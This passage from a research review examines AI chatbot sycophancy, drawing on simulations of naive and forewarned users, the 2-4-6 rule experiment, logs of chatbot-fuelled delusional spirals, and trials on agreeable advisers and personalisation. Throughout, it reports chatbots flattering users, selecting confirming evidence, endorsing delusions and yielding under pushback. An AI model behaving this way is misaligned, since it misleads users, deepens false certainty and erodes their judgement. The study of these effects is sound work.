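Accuracy also protects users less when the chatbot has more findings to choose from. Chandra and colleagues used two to keep the simulation simple. With ten findings, at least one would be alarming 99.4% of the time, and a chatbot that always flattered could support almost any opinion with something true. By the same rough calculation, it would make nearly 50% of naive users falsely certain, about as many as a chatbot that invents its findings. On most disputed questions, a chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten findings to choose from, so citing real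 sources may protect users much less than the simulation suggests.

### What a warning can do

The researchers also simulated a forewarned user. She knows both of the chatbot's strategies but not how often it uses each, so she estimates the sycophancy rate during the conversation while working out whether the vaccine is safe.

Forewarned users became falsely certain far less often. PPC Land notes that graphs of their results need a scale of only 0 to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. But the warning didn't remove the effect completely. With a chatbot that could invent findings, false certainty exceeded the impartial baseline at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and declined from 0.6 upwards. With a chatbot limited to the truth, it exceeded the baseline at rates of 0.2 and higher.

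A forewarned user is safer with a very sycophantic chatbot than with a moderately sycophantic one because she can recognise it more easily. While she is undecided, she voices each view about equally often, so an impartial chatbot would support what she has just said about half the time. A chatbot that always flatters supports her ten times out of ten, which an impartial one would do with a probability of only about 1 in 1,024. At a sycophancy rate of 0.3, the chatbot supports her about 65% of the time, and an impartial one could easily agree with her six or seven times out of ten by chance.

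Once she suspects flattery, she gives agreement less weight, much as she would for any poor source under the reliability rule. If she knew the flattery rate was 0.5, a reply that agreed with her would multiply the odds of her view by only 1.14 instead of 1.5, and she would need 35 such replies to become 99% sure. At a rate of 0.8, she would need 104, which is more than the simulation's 100 rounds. A reply that contradicts her still counts in full, because only the impartial strategy can produce one.

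When the chatbot invents nearly everything, a forewarned user learns to ignore it, and her confidence stays close to 50%. She avoids the false belief but doesn't find out that the vaccine is safe.

That may also help explain why a chatbot limited to the truth misled forewarned users more often than one that could invent findings. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths are harder to detect. This is plausible, since even a truthful chatbot that always flatters can support an undecided user only 74% of the time. But users can also learn from true findings, and anyone who learns from real evidence will occasionally become confident of something false. A user who gets no usable evidence can't become confident of anything, so counting only false certainty makes an uninformative chatbot look safer.

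The risk that remains after a warning is small. A user who starts at even odds and understands her source correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood. For the forewarned user, this limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues rightly point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people, but by the same rough calculation, an impartial chatbot would leave 0.7% of naive users falsely certain.

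Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from the naive user's wrong assumption about the chatbot. Economists call someone like her a misspecified Bayesian. *Misspecified Bayesianism* defines this as a person who applies Bayes' rule to a possibly mistaken model of where her signals come from. She is perfectly rational only in that she reasons correctly from her wrong assumption.

A real warning would probably work less well than the simulated one. The forewarned user in the simulation knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, while a real user who reads a banner learns only that a chatbot may be too agreeable. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues also cite research in which some people who noticed the flattery became more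 sceptical, while others accepted or even welcomed it.

### Surer without being closer to the truth

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study a milder kind of sycophancy. Their chatbot gives the user examples that would be typical if her guess were right, rather than looking for the most flattering reply. They show that this makes each person surer but leaves people's beliefs unchanged on average.

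Suppose Ana is considering several hypotheses and gives each one, h, a probability p(h). She tells the chatbot one of them, picked in proportion to these probabilities. The chatbot then produces an example, d, with the probability that d would have if her stated hypothesis were true. Taking into account all the hypotheses she might have stated, the overall chance of seeing d is

Σ p(h) × p(d | h), summed over all hypotheses

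This is exactly how likely Ana already thought d was, so the examples arrive as often as she expects. After seeing d, she uses Bayes' rule, and her new belief in a hypothesis is

p(h) × p(d | h) ÷ (the overall chance of d)

Her average new belief is the sum, over every possible example d, of her new belief after seeing d times the overall chance of d. The overall chance of d cancels out, leaving the sum of p(h) × p(d | h) over all examples. The chances of all the examples under a single hypothesis add up to 1, so the total is p(h), the belief she started with.

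In the vaccine example, suppose Ana is 60% sure that the vaccine is safe. She says so 60% of the time, and the chatbot then has a 60% chance of giving a reassuring example. The other 40% of the time she voices a worry, and the chance of a reassuring example is 40%. She therefore sees a reassuring example 52% of the time, which raises her belief to 69.2%. She sees an alarming one 48% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. Her average belief afterward is 0.52 × 69.2 + 0.48 × 50, or 60%, the same as before.

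But no individual stays at the average. Because the examples arrive exactly as often as Ana expects, the conversation looks to her like real learning. It unfolds as if someone had first picked one of her hypotheses at random, in proportion to her beliefs, and made it true. As it goes on, she becomes increasingly certain of one hypothesis, and the chance that it is the right one equals the probability she first gave the right one. If 100 people each start out 60% sure of something true, about 60 will end up certain of it and the other 40 certain that it is false.

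Users' beliefs become less accurate as a result. Someone who is 60% sure of a true claim has a squared error of 0.16. If 40 out of 100 people are certain the claim is false and the other 60 are certain it is true, their average squared error is 0.40.

In this model, the chatbot makes Ana more certain without determining what she becomes certain of. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot also slightly strengthens whichever side she already favours, because when it flatters, it always supplies a finding that agrees with her. If Ana is 60% sure and the chatbot always flatters, her average belief after one message is 61.5%.

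### Finding a rule about even numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. They showed 557 online participants the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. All three numbers had to be even, but many people first guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that increase by two.

Participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in total. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences:

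| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Fitting the rule but contradicting the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Fitting both the rule and the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot (p < 0.001). Someone who thinks the numbers increase by two learns nothing from 8-10-12, because it fits both that guess and the real rule. A random sequence of even numbers will usually disprove a narrow guess immediately.

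The confidence results also fit the model. The default chatbot made people slightly more confident (p = 0.009), while random sequences made them much less confident. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points for those who got confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 points for those who got contradicting ones.

Other comparisons were weaker. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming sequences than with contradicting ones, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.143). The default chatbot did worse than the one that contradicted people, but the difference was barely significant (one-sided p = 0.043), and its 95% interval includes zero. Contradiction may have helped less than random examples because it can rule out one guess while leaving a similar one possible. For example, the sequence 2-8-14 refutes "increases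 by two" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order".

The default chatbot did not differ reliably from the one that confirmed people's guesses, either in how many people found the rule (p = 0.686) or in how much more confident they became (p = 0.159). Batista and Griffiths call the two statistically equivalent, but their test of discovery rates counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, a limit about twice the default chatbot's discovery rate. The chatbot that contradicted people had a discovery rate only 8.2 points above the default's, which is within the same limit.

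A fifth group talked to a chatbot that praised their thinking and had no instructions about which sequences to give. Of this group, 11.8% found the rule, more than with the default chatbot, though by a rough calculation the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14). So there is no sign that praise itself stopped people from finding the rule, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

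It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons it might have confirmed people's guesses, including that it took a stated guess as a request to check that guess and that its training rewarded agreement. Dropout also differed, with 16.1% of those who saw random sequences giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. If the people who left were mostly stuck, the 29.5% is somewhat too high, but dropout on this scale couldn't explain a fivefold difference.

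### When the evidence is partly useful or partly familiar

Chandra and colleagues' model allows only two possible answers, but this matters little because Batista and Griffiths' proof works for any number of hypotheses. With more hypotheses, the user will often start with less belief in the right one, so she is less likely to end up certain of it.

The weight of each message matters more. In the simulation, each of the 100 messages gives Ana a separate finding. In a real conversation, a chatbot often repeats itself, and a careful listener wouldn't count a repeated argument as new evidence. Most people also give advice too little weight. If Ana gave each message half the weight it should have under Bayes' rule, she would need 23 net messages instead of 12 to become 99% sure.

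This weakens one of Chandra and colleagues' main arguments, that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is reasonable for the forewarned user. But the naive user fully trusts a source that doesn't deserve it, so a stubborn or distracted person could easily do better.

The models also assume that a sycophantic reply has no value beyond its agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that a real chatbot can flatter people and still be useful. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, such as how to divide an investment. People first said which way they were leaning, and most then discussed the decision with a chatbot. It raised 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

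Yet the chatbot moved people's choices 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leanings, compared with people who had no chat. It also made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. A more sycophantic version shifted choices less, but they still didn't become more extreme than without a chat (p = 0.34). Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot brought up things people had overlooked.

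In Chandra and colleagues' model, every finding is equally new to Ana. In real life, she may already know most of the arguments for her own side, so she learns more from the few arguments against it. That advantage could disappear if she discussed one idea for weeks, but the experiment doesn't test this because people had one conversation about each decision.

### Outside evidence and other people

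Ana could also read a newspaper or ask her doctor. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model this with a single number, H, which is the logarithm of the odds of the false belief. It is 0 when the user is undecided. In the simplest case,

rate of change of H = a × H − 2r × sinh(H)

Here a, the strength of the feedback, is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user responds to flattery. The other term pulls the user back towards being undecided, with a strength set by r.

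When H is small, sinh(H) is close to H, so the rate of change is about (a − 2r) × H. If a is less than 2r, any leaning fades. If a is greater, the leaning grows until the pull back towards 50% balances it. With r at 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. At a = 0.9, the user returns to 50%, and at a = 2 she settles at about 90% confidence in whichever view she happened to lean towards.

Chandra and colleagues found no such safe range, since even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 did some harm. The results differ because Ghosh and colleagues assume that a user drifts back to being undecided when nothing influences her, while a Bayesian user keeps everything she has learned.

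Good outside evidence steadily pushes a user towards the truth and, if strong enough, can pull her out of a false belief. A chatbot that selects true evidence to suit the user is harder to counter. The evidence it supplies grows with her belief, so it adds to *a*. The more she trusts cited sources, the sooner she passes the tipping point. However, the comparison favours the hallucinating chatbot, because Ghosh and colleagues let it keep supplying authentic evidence that doesn't depend on the user's belief.

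Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti's *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) places such users in a social network, where each person's beliefs also move towards those of the people they know. Without help, the simulated network stayed stuck in the false belief. It escaped when the researchers turned a small share of the best-connected people into "teachers" whose beliefs moved steadily towards the truth. But the researchers assumed that these teachers ignore both the chatbot and their friends, so the simulation shows only that people who are already immune to influence can help.

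A misled user can also mislead her friends. Konigsberg had each simulated user talk for ten rounds to a second person who trusted her. When the user had spoken to a chatbot that always flattered and could invent findings, the second person's belief in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower than when the chatbot was impartial. When the user had been warned beforehand, the drop was still 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that warnings protect the user but hardly protect the people she talks to.

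The two losses differ more than they appear to. When a chatbot always flatters, about half of naive users become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood, so the people they talk to stay at 50% on average. Forewarned users stay undecided, and so do their friends. By a rough calculation, the whole 11 points is what the second person would have gained from a well-informed friend. A forewarned user therefore fails to inform her friend, which is a real loss but a much smaller problem than spreading a delusion.

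### Chatbots that change during the conversation

Chandra and colleagues keep the sycophancy rate fixed and cite research that puts it between 50% and 70% for leading models. That range may be too high for this purpose, because going along with a user who is right doesn't show that a model ignores the truth. Batista and Griffiths report from the same research that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

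The chatbot's rate of sycophancy may also change as it adapts. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is. This adaptation speeds up the spiral, and sycophancy can emerge from the feedback between user and chatbot.

Real conversations suggest another feedback loop that the simulation leaves out. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom had come to believe that a chatbot was conscious or that they had made a scientific breakthrough. A language model marked 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each of these messages raised the chance of another, and how quickly that influence faded.

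Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, with an immediate coefficient of 5.68. The chatbot's immediate influence on users was much weaker, at 1.25, but it faded more slowly and was the larger of the two after about two turns. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one without the chatbot's influence on users.

The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest accumulated influence. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, and this effect took about two and a half turns to halve. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, each reply depends only on what the user has just said.

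These estimates show which messages tended to follow which, but something else could have caused both. A user's worsening illness, for example, might affect both what she writes and how the chatbot replies. The logs can't show how common such spirals are, because they come mostly from a group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Human raters agreed only moderately on which messages were delusional.

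If a chatbot's earlier replies keep a delusion going, starting a new conversation might help more than a warning, provided the chatbot doesn't remember the old one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using separate conversations to test for sycophancy. An undecided user can open several, lean slightly in a different direction in each, and see whether the chatbot's evidence shifts to match.

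## Experiments on people who take advice from agreeable AI

To learn how a chatbot's agreement affects ordinary users, researchers randomly assign them to a chatbot that takes their side or to one that doesn't, and compare what they think afterwards. These experiments are needed because chat logs from people who felt harmed by a chatbot can't show how agreement affects everyone else. Most of the experiments concern personal matters, such as quarrels with friends or family, where nobody can look up the right answer.

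These experiments rarely test reciprocity of influence. Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she skipped her sister's party because she was tired, and it replies that she did nothing wrong. The chatbot hasn't given up an opinion of its own, as the listening partner in the dot-location experiments did whenever he moved his estimate, so Ana has no concession to return. Researchers also tend to ask how much people trust a chatbot, which is different from how much weight they give its advice. In the donation experiment, people trusted ChatGPT more than human advisers but didn't follow its advice any more closely.

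### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 language models with human judges. They used 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 posts.

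For the advice requests and the harmful actions, another language model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated

endorsement rate = replies that affirm the user's action ÷ (replies that affirm it + replies that don't)

Humans affirmed the user's action in 39% of their answers to the advice requests, while the models did so in about 87% on average, 48 points more. The models also sided with the user in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. Cheng and colleagues summarise this as the models affirming users 49% more often than humans do, which appears to be a difference in percentage points.

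The rate leaves out replies that took no clear position. The median model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, but models still affirmed more often than humans did when the researchers counted the unclear replies in other ways.

The forum result is weaker evidence than it looks. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, so humans score 0% by design, and any mistake a model makes counts as siding with the user. According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models could choose only between two verdicts on these posts, so a model that answered at random would have scored 50%. Testing the models on posts in which readers had backed the writer would show whether they favour users or judge these conflicts poorly in general.

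The 11 models came out in 2025 or earlier. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) tested ten newer models on 20 real conflicts from workplaces and Reddit, and had the models score each other's replies for sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average score, and GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest. Personal conflicts drew more sycophantic replies than work conflicts (p = 0.023). Conlon and Schwardmann sent their experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time in how far the replies favoured the user's leaning.

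### Telling people they were right, or that they were wrong

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four forum posts. Forum readers had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read one reply, which either supported them or agreed with the forum readers.

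In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were among people whose adviser supported them.

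| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those whose adviser had supported them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

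But the other adviser told everybody that they had behaved badly, so each figure in the table is the difference between groups pushed in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often read neutral replies as mild approval. They also didn't ask people how right they felt before the conversation. We therefore can't calculate how much either adviser influenced people, or say which influenced them more.

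No one knew who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live conversations, either. A participant who had done nothing wrong would have been better off with the agreeable chatbot. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that agreement made people's judgement worse, if we accept the forum's verdict as the standard.

In the live chats, people rated the supportive chatbot's integrity 9% higher than the critical chatbot's and its capability 8% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

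The experiment with labelled replies shows that a label can change how much people trust an adviser without detectably changing the adviser's influence. Participants read the same words whether the replies were labelled as human or AI. They rated the supposed human 1.09 points higher for integrity and 0.56 points higher for capability on a scale from 0 to 7, but the label made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

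Support from a human did not affect the participants here more than support from an AI, which is also evidence against reciprocity as the reason agreement worked. In the dot-location experiments, people returned influence only to a partner they believed was human, so if the participants here had been repaying the adviser for its support, a human's support should have affected them more.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

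*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing neutral comparison. Its sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views. Because the model tended to agree with people even without being told to, the neutral chatbot's ordinary replies went through a second step that removed any words of validation.

Four short studies accompany a longer trial. In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what they would want from someone close to them or from an AI system. They wanted understanding and care much more from people than from AI, by 0.77 standard deviations, but wanted information equally from both.

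Another 391 people then used one of the two chatbots to discuss a problem. Those who used the sycophantic one felt no better informed, but they felt more cared for (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more valued (by 0.73), which is what people had said they wanted from friends.

The trial assigned 1,364 Americans to have 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have none. The chatbot users talked about situations in which they were considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. Each week they separately rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to friends or family.

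People generally preferred asking friends and family to asking the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one (p = 0.034). By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it as to ask friends and family.

To explain the shift, Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. They measured how much more understood people felt with the sycophantic chatbot, then multiplied that increase by the strength of the link between feeling understood and preferring AI advice. The result was 0.22 points, or 59% of the 0.37-point shift. The same calculation gave 48% for finding the conversations helpful and 34% for feeling good after them. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap,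 as someone who feels understood will often find the conversation helpful too.

The researchers found no evidence that certainty explained any of the shift, because users of the sycophantic chatbot were not reliably more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. But in the study of 391 people, those who used the sycophantic chatbot said that it gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next.

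A mediation analysis also can't prove that feeling understood caused the shift, because the researchers controlled which chatbot each person used but not how understood that person felt. Someone who enjoyed the chatbot for another reason might have rated it highly for understanding and also wanted to use it again.

Of the measures taken from the individual conversations, only the feeling of being understood rose over the three weeks. It rose with both chatbots, but faster with the sycophantic one than with the neutral one. The conversations took place every other day, and neither chatbot kept any memory from one to the next, so the rise can't have come from the chatbots accumulating information about their users.

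Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, p = 0.022), although they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one possible reason, that the chatbot had turned users against the people they argued with, in an experiment with 1,099 more people. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person than those who used the neutral one, and no less likely to consider that person's point of view.

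This makes the lack of a neutral comparison in Cheng and colleagues' experiments more important. Some of the difference they found may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to admit fault. However, the two results don't contradict each other, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right oneself.

The trial provides little evidence about reciprocity. The chatbot supported users from its first reply, and the trial mainly tested where they would go for advice, not how far they would follow it. Users of the sycophantic chatbot did report stronger intentions to act on its advice. But if Ana already plans to end a friendship and the chatbot tells her to, she may end it because of her plan rather than the advice.

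In the last study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it more often said that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it was the most objective. People cited useful advice as a reason about equally often whichever chatbot they chose.

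### Where approval parts from accuracy

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the default, which is what most people encounter, with no instructions about how to treat the user. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. A mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right and criticised gently. A strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of accuracy and moved towards the user's position when the user pushed back.

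The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. Even the default version agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time, on questions where a neutral model would agree 50% of the time. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the strongly sycophantic version ended up with the correct answer on only 8.7% of questions. All four versions did about equally well on a general-knowledge test without such pressure, so the instructions hadn't made the model less knowledgeable.

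Then 200 people discussed three policy proposals, including a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the versions. Another 198 wrote two complaint emails and revised them after getting feedback from one of the versions.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions where the person's opinion changed | Discussions where their confidence fell | Improvement in emails (on a 0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
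| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

People approved least of the objective version. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points below the default for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the default. A company would therefore gain little approval by making its chatbot more flattering than this default, but could lose some by making it more objective.

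The gap in the title compares results from two different tasks. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions with a simulated user, and approval in conversations about policies that have no correct answer. Their results therefore don't show that participants preferred wrong answers to right ones. The objective version may also have lost approval because of how it voiced disagreement, since its instructions changed its tone as well as its opinions.

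Opinions changed about equally often with all four versions (p = 0.671), but the direction differed. Compared with the default, the objective version moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals (p = 0.002). Opinions grew stronger in 19% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 28% with the default. If most participants began in favour, which is likely for proposals such as a four-day working week, the objective version moved them further from their original views than the default did, even though they trusted it less.

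The changes people made to their emails are consistent with this. People who got feedback from the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one (p = 0.018). They may have given its advice more weight, or it may have given them more criticism to deal with. A language model that wasn't told which version had helped rated the final emails about equally good in all four groups (p = 0.959), so the extra words brought no detectable gain in quality.

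These versions differed in how readily they yielded, unlike Cheng and colleagues' chatbots. That brings the experiment closer to reciprocity, but people exchanged only three or four messages per topic and may seldom have pushed back hard enough to see the chatbot yield. Naveed and Fain also didn't record the chatbot's own position on each proposal, so its influence can't be calculated.

### When people notice

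People don't always trust an AI more when it agrees with them more. Yu and Rau had a language model write five replies to each of several conflicts, ranging from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to gushing. A total of 1,003 people rated the replies, 501 for personal conflicts and 502 for conflicts at work. They recognised the more sycophantic replies as such, and perceived sycophancy rose most between mild support and open side-taking. They trusted the neutral or mildly supportive replies most and found them most competent.

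Cheng and colleagues compared supportive advice with critical advice and left out advice that fell between the two, where trust was highest. This helps explain why they found that people trust a sycophantic adviser more.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also suggests that a chatbot can agree with people more than they like. They instructed one version of their chatbot to make participants feel confident about the way they were leaning, which raised the share of its arguments on the participant's side from 62% to 77%. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one (both p < 0.01). They were also slightly less keen to use it again, though this difference was marginally significant.

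That seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that most people chose the sycophantic chatbot. But the alternatives in that study were a chatbot that offered no validation and one that challenged people, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot was already fairly agreeable. The subject probably matters too, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly divided money or estimated numbers, and someone with a personal problem may want sympathy more than counterarguments. Yu and Rau's participants generally rated gushing replies as less warm than mildly supportive ones, but in conflicts over personal relationships, warmth ratings rose again for the most gushing replies.

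People can also trust a chatbot less when it agrees with false beliefs. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a language model, and some of them used a version that did this. That group showed trust in the model only 58% of the time and said afterwards that they trusted it less than before, while stated trust rose in the other group. The study is unusual in measuring people's behavior as well as their stated trust, so the 58% is more informative about influence than a questionnaire would be.

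*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people notice sycophancy for themselves outside the laboratory. It draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Some users proposed a deliberately bad business idea to see whether ChatGPT would object. Others asked the same question in different tones, asked a rival chatbot, or pretended to be a different person.

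One user complained that ChatGPT said he was correct whenever he pushed back. He knew he wasn't always correct, and said he could no longer trust its judgement. He was reacting to yielding rather than to flattery. In the experiment with the robot iCub, people similarly thought less of the robot when it gave way to them. Another user abandoned a project after concluding that ChatGPT's praise for it had meant nothing.

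About 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, according to a rough count based on word lists. Around 9.5% were negative about sycophancy and 10% were positive. Those who welcomed it included people dealing with trauma or loneliness, some of whom knew that the chatbot would support almost anything and valued it for that reason. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "flattery", so the figures describe people who had already noticed sycophancy and can't show how many users never notice it.

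Many people probably don't notice when a chatbot moves toward their view. In Sun and Wang's experiment on self-driving cars, people rated how far the chatbot had adapted to them, giving 4.58 out of 7 to the one that moved to their side and 4.01 to the one that stayed balanced. People who hardly notice the move are unlikely to feel that they owe the chatbot anything.

Those who did notice disagreed about what it meant. Twenty-six people whose chatbot both adapted to them and complimented them wrote sceptical comments, and one called it a "yes man". But a man whose chatbot adapted to him without complimenting him decided that it agreed because he was making good points.

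Sun and Wang also report that adapting reinforced people's opinions. When the chatbot gave no compliments, 73% of people kept or strengthened their original view if it adapted, compared with 57% if it stayed balanced. However, these figures include people whose view didn't change, and the average change was no larger with the chatbot that adapted, so that chatbot may simply have given people no reason to reconsider.

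### Liking, feeling heard and apparent confirmation

An agreeable adviser might influence people because they like it, because it makes them feel heard, or because they take its agreement as independent confirmation that they are right. The experiments only partly separate these explanations.

Of the possible explanations for the effects of agreeable advice, a friendly manner has the strongest evidence against it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half of the replies were warm and informal and the other half were neutral and machine-like, with the same content. The style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of arguments on the participant's side predicted the chatbot's effect on decisions better than flattery did. People may still like an adviser because it agrees with them,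 and no experiment here varied that liking separately from agreement.

Some evidence suggests that people return to a chatbot because they feel heard. It is unclear whether feeling heard also makes them follow its advice, because Ibrahim and colleagues analysed where people would turn for help. Their sycophantic chatbot also combined understanding with approval. A chatbot could show understanding without approval, for example by accurately restating Ana's reasons for skipping the party and then telling her that she should apologise. If she felt just as understood and was just as keen to return, developers could offer the comfort of being understood without the agreement.

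Confirmation fits the effects on judgement best. Support had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or unbiased about as often as the critical one. People who believe a second opinion is impartial should become surer when it matches their own, as the naive user did in the simulations. Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery experiment also fits, since confirming examples seemed to hinder people more than praise did. But Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity and didn't vary it, so people may have called a supportive adviser objective because they already felt they were in the right.

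To test for reciprocity, researchers would have to keep the final agreement the same and vary only whether the chatbot visibly changed its position. One chatbot could agree with Ana about the party from its first reply, and another only after she had answered its objections. If she then followed the second chatbot's advice more closely on an unrelated matter, she might be returning the favour, or she might consider it a better judge because it was harder to persuade. Telling half of the participants that they were talking to a person would help distinguish these explanations, because only reciprocity should depend on whether participants believed that.

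## A five-day trial of AI advisers that remember the user

A chatbot that remembers Ana's sister, her job and last week's quarrel can tailor its advice to her without agreeing with her. If knowing a user were enough to gain influence, people would take more advice from a chatbot that remembers them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. Their 992 participants each talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days.

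### What the chatbots knew

All participants first answered a long survey about their background, values, personality, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. The control group's chatbot started afresh each day. The memory group's chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, updated after each session. The survey group's chatbot received a profile that a language model had written from the survey answers.

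Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how to plan a difficult conversation. The researchers instructed both personalised chatbots to use information about the user without mentioning that they had it. For someone who liked quiet places, for example, the chatbot should recommend the library as a good, quiet spot without referring to the person's tastes.

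Participants noticed the difference. Compared with the control group, the memory group scored the chatbot 0.80 points higher and the survey group 0.94 points higher on a seven-point scale of how personalised it seemed.

### Five days brought people closer, but personalisation didn't

The researchers measured closeness by asking participants to choose one of seven pictures in which two circles, representing the participant and the chatbot, overlapped to different degrees. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first conversation to the last. Participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful. Each of these measures rose at about the same rate in all three groups.

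Average closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. By a rough calculation, neither kind of personalisation could have raised closeness by much more than 0.3 points.

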